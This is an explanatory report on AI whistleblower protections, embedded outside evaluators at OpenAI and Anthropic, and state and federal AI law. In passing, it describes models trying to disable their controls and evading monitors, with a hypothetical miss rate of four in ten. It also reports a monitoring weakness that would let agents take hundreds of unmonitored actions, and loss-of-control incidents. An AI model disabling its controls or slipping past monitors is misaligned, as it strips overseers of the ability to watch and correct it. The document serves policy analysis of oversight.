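The United States has no comparable federal law for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with a matching bill in the House, but it does not appear to have passed. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's contracts could punish people for talking to regulators. Grassley's staff then asked the company for records twice, but it had not supplied them by 1 August, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI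 to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). OpenAI said its policy protected reports to government agencies.

| | California: SB 53 | EU: directive and AI Act | UK: 1996 act | US: federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Staff who work on critical safety risks | Nearly anyone who learns of a breach through work | Workers | Employees and contractors |
| Which concerns count | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Lawbreaking, danger to health or safety, and some others | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, or failure to respond to a specific danger |
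| Where to report outside | Attorney general or a federal authority | Regulators; the public under conditions | Regulators; others under conditions | Regulators or Congress |
| Reply owed | Monthly updates from large developers | Feedback with grounds, within about three months | None in general | None |
| Main remedy | Damages, court orders and legal fees | Set by national law; employer must justify its action | Uncapped compensation | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

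### A dangerous design that breaks no law

The staff who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024 complained that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks of AI are not yet regulated. The dispute at OpenAI over designs that are harder to monitor is an example, since no law specifically forbids a company from building a model that reasons without writing down its steps.

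Suppose Dana objects to such a design. If she writes only that opaque models are a bad idea, SB 53 probably does not protect her, because that is an opinion about research policy. Suppose instead that the company's monitors caught nearly all of the old model's attempts to disable its controls but miss four in ten of the new model's. She can then point to a specific danger, because California's list includes a model escaping its developer's control. She would still need good reason to believe that it could lead to an incident as large as the act describes.

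In Europe, a "breach" includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without violating its wording. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Dana could therefore report that her company had adopted the design without properly assessing how it would affect monitoring, even though the design itself is legal.

British whistleblowing law does not require a disclosure to be about lawbreaking if someone's health or safety is "likely to be endangered". But in *Kraus v Penna* (2004), a case about legal obligations, the Employment Appeal Tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. An employer could argue that a 5% chance of disaster falls short of that. Dana could answer that exposing people to a 5% chance of death already endangers them. I know of no ruling that settles this for an AI model.

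So a concern about a lawful design can qualify, but much depends on how the employee words it. Dana therefore has a reason to write her first memo with a judge in mind, and her manager may respond by calling a lawyer before he has read her results.

California's SB 53 might protect what Mikita Balesni told an OpenAI board member about model designs, if he described a specific catastrophic danger. It would be much harder to argue that the law covers his exchanges with Ryan Greenblatt, because Greenblatt was neither a government official nor one of Balesni's colleagues. OpenAI's stated case against Balesni and Tomek Korbak was about contact with outsiders like Greenblatt.

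### Federal drafts that would override state law

In 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans and tests, get independent evaluations or report incidents. Wiblin writes that the bill would undo most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. After public criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite this part. According to Wiblin, the company had so far offered to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate the existence of kill switches.

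The effect of such a law on California's whistleblower rules is less clear. Even if Congress left those rules in place, they could protect fewer people. Someone who reports that her company has broken its safety framework is protected because SB 53 requires the company to follow that framework. If federal law removed that requirement, she would have to show a catastrophic danger or find another law the company had broken.

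In December 2025, Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge some state AI laws in court and told advisers to draft a federal law overriding them. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and Congress does not appear to have passed a law overriding SB 53.

### Evaluators inside the company

Even an honest, protected whistleblower can be wrong, so outsiders also need a way to check her claims. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access".

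GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published nine days later, recommended that such assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate problems. It proposed that evaluators start by examining how companies monitor their own AI agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether models behave as intended.

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question these without revealing what they cover.

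Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Architecture was the subject of Balesni's proposal, so even this agreement might not let an outsider settle a dispute like his. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report, has more limited access than METR and needs approval to publish.

OpenAI had already tried something similar. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers worked on site, accompanied by OpenAI staff, and used company devices that never left the building. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not checked the fixes.

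OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which the public got only a broad summary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. METR said OpenAI had removed some of its findings, according to Hindustan Times. The pilot still did some good if the fixes work, but readers of the summary cannot tell whether the missing material was a trade secret or evidence of a serious failure.

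On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from a score. METR had proposed a broader survey, and was still negotiating with OpenAI over the scope of a second assessment of the monitoring system. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Zvi points out that none of the four is tasked with checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

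Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. It can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models.

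| | METR at Anthropic | Pilot at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people; length not public | Two people, three weeks | Six people, four months | Team size not public; six weeks |
| Access | Similar to the risk teams', with some subjects excluded | Code, documents and some staff | Selected models, training records and approved staff | A few models, selected tests and safety documents |
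| Redactions | Narrowly defined; METR can challenge them publicly | The evaluators could not independently disclose them | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions | Transluce can say if they affected its conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit, because staff may be most worried about those models. However, Transluce will give its complete report to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can act on it even if the public never sees it. Transluce can also take disputes about access to the committee.

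### What an employee can tell an evaluator

Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, before it can publish what employees say.

Suppose Dana works under these terms and her manager has told her not to record a failed test. If she is not on the list of approved employees, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with her, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Her employer would then know that she had approached an evaluator.

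If Dana is on the list, she can describe the test. Apollo can then ask the company to confirm what she said, or look for proof elsewhere, such as records of the computing time she used. If the company refuses and Apollo finds nothing, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. Readers would learn that something was missing, though perhaps not that it was a failed safety test. Asking for confirmation could also expose Dana, especially if only she and two colleagues knew about the test.

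The rule sensibly aims to keep Apollo from publishing gossip, since Dana may have misunderstood her manager. A careful newspaper would also seek confirmation, but it would not first have to tell her employer that she had called.

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed all object to the terms. According to Zvi, they argue that the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. Balesni says nobody at the company had a good answer when he objected to the bargaining over auditors' access. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

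Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack. This matters because when staff warn leadership and get no answer, the warning often exists only as a message. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can set different terms for each evaluator. The magazine has an interest in the matter, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

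OpenAI answers that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also says evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. AI companies reasonably worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, since people do move between these organisations.

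OpenAI's record on outside testing is also better than some of this criticism suggests. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked it first among developers for risk assessment, partly because it works with a range of external testers. The November agreements give outsiders more than they had a year earlier, though Anthropic's agreement suggests that OpenAI could offer more without giving them access to everything.

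Fear of leaks can justify limits on what evaluators publish about a model's design, but it is a weaker reason for a company to know which employees want to talk to evaluators. OpenAI could let any employee speak to an evaluator in private and still review the report for trade secrets before publication.

### Who can change the decision

An evaluator's report has no force unless someone with authority acts on it. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model and require it to restrict or withdraw the model. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for OpenAI, and does not itself authorize an order to stop a launch.

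California has other ways to put pressure on OpenAI. In a November lawsuit, the attorney general describes the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro, and blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI disputes the claims. California and Delaware also obtained 20 concessions when they let the company restructure. One requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission in safety and security decisions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). A director who approved a launch just to protect revenue would break that requirement, though the states would need evidence of the director's reasons.

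Under Anthropic's draft bill, the federal government could halt a model's training only if the commerce secretary persuaded a particular court in Washington that the danger was imminent. The halt would expire after 45 days. Wiblin thinks this would make a dangerous company too hard to stop. He also grants that, after its fights with the Trump administration, Anthropic had reason to fear giving federal officials broad power over AI companies.

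Members of Congress can ask questions less formally, by letter. Greg Casar and nineteen other House Democrats sent OpenAI a letter with 11 sets of questions on 29 October. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep the pause on the company's most capable models until independent oversight was in place, Constantin reports.

OpenAI could hardly make the first promise without conditions, because safety information can include instructions for a weapon or details a rival could copy. But it could promise not to punish anyone for giving relevant information to an evaluator already bound to secrecy. That would protect many of the conversations its former researchers say their colleagues now avoid.

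No answer from OpenAI seems to have become public after the 13 November deadline, though it may have replied privately. It had answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August. Three days after the deadline, OpenAI announced the four evaluation agreements. These meet part of the request for oversight, but OpenAI linked them to the White House accord it had signed in September. Individual members of Congress cannot force a company to reply, but a committee can issue a subpoena.

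### The case for public pressure, and its cost

Wiblin wants more people inside and outside AI companies to object publicly when those companies do something wrong. He thinks such objections have achieved a remarkable amount for the effort involved, and he credits both companies' fear of losing staff and the many employees who want to do the right thing. He also argues that AI is developing so quickly that governments may respond too slowly.

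Some contract disputes support him. OpenAI and Google both backed away from their non-disparagement clauses within ten days of the publicity. In both cases, people could read the clauses for themselves, and the company could concede without delaying a product or losing a customer.

Pressure worked less well where the company had more to lose. About 600 Google employees could not stop the Pentagon agreement. The outcry over Anthropic's draft bill led the company to promise changes and Amodei to admit that it could have handled the matter better, but Wiblin says Anthropic had not yet agreed to let states halt dangerous training. Campaigners also tend to remember the times a company gave way, which makes their record look better than it is.

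Publicity can damage the cause it is meant to help. Outsiders learned something important about monitorability from The Information's report on Astra's design, but the report also prompted OpenAI's leak investigation and, according to the dismissed researchers, set back their work on an agreement between companies.

OpenAI defended the dismissals in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, saying that spirited and critical debates about safety happen there every day and that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". Executives who expect their messages to appear in newspapers will write fewer of them, and safety staff will know less about what the company plans.

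An example with invented numbers shows how this could cancel the benefit. Suppose staff report 20 safety problems a year and executives fix half of them, or ten. After a public scandal, executives fix 80% of the problems they hear about, but frightened staff report only 12, so the company fixes 9.6 a year, slightly fewer than before. If staff had reported 15, it would have fixed 12.

The effect of going public depends largely on what people expose and how. A campaign against a contract clause gives employees little reason to stop reporting problems, and may make reporting safer. A leaked internal safety memo can reveal a danger that outsiders would not otherwise have known about, but the leak may also discourage other researchers from writing such memos. Anyone considering taking a memo to a journalist could first ask whether a regulator or the board could act on it in time.
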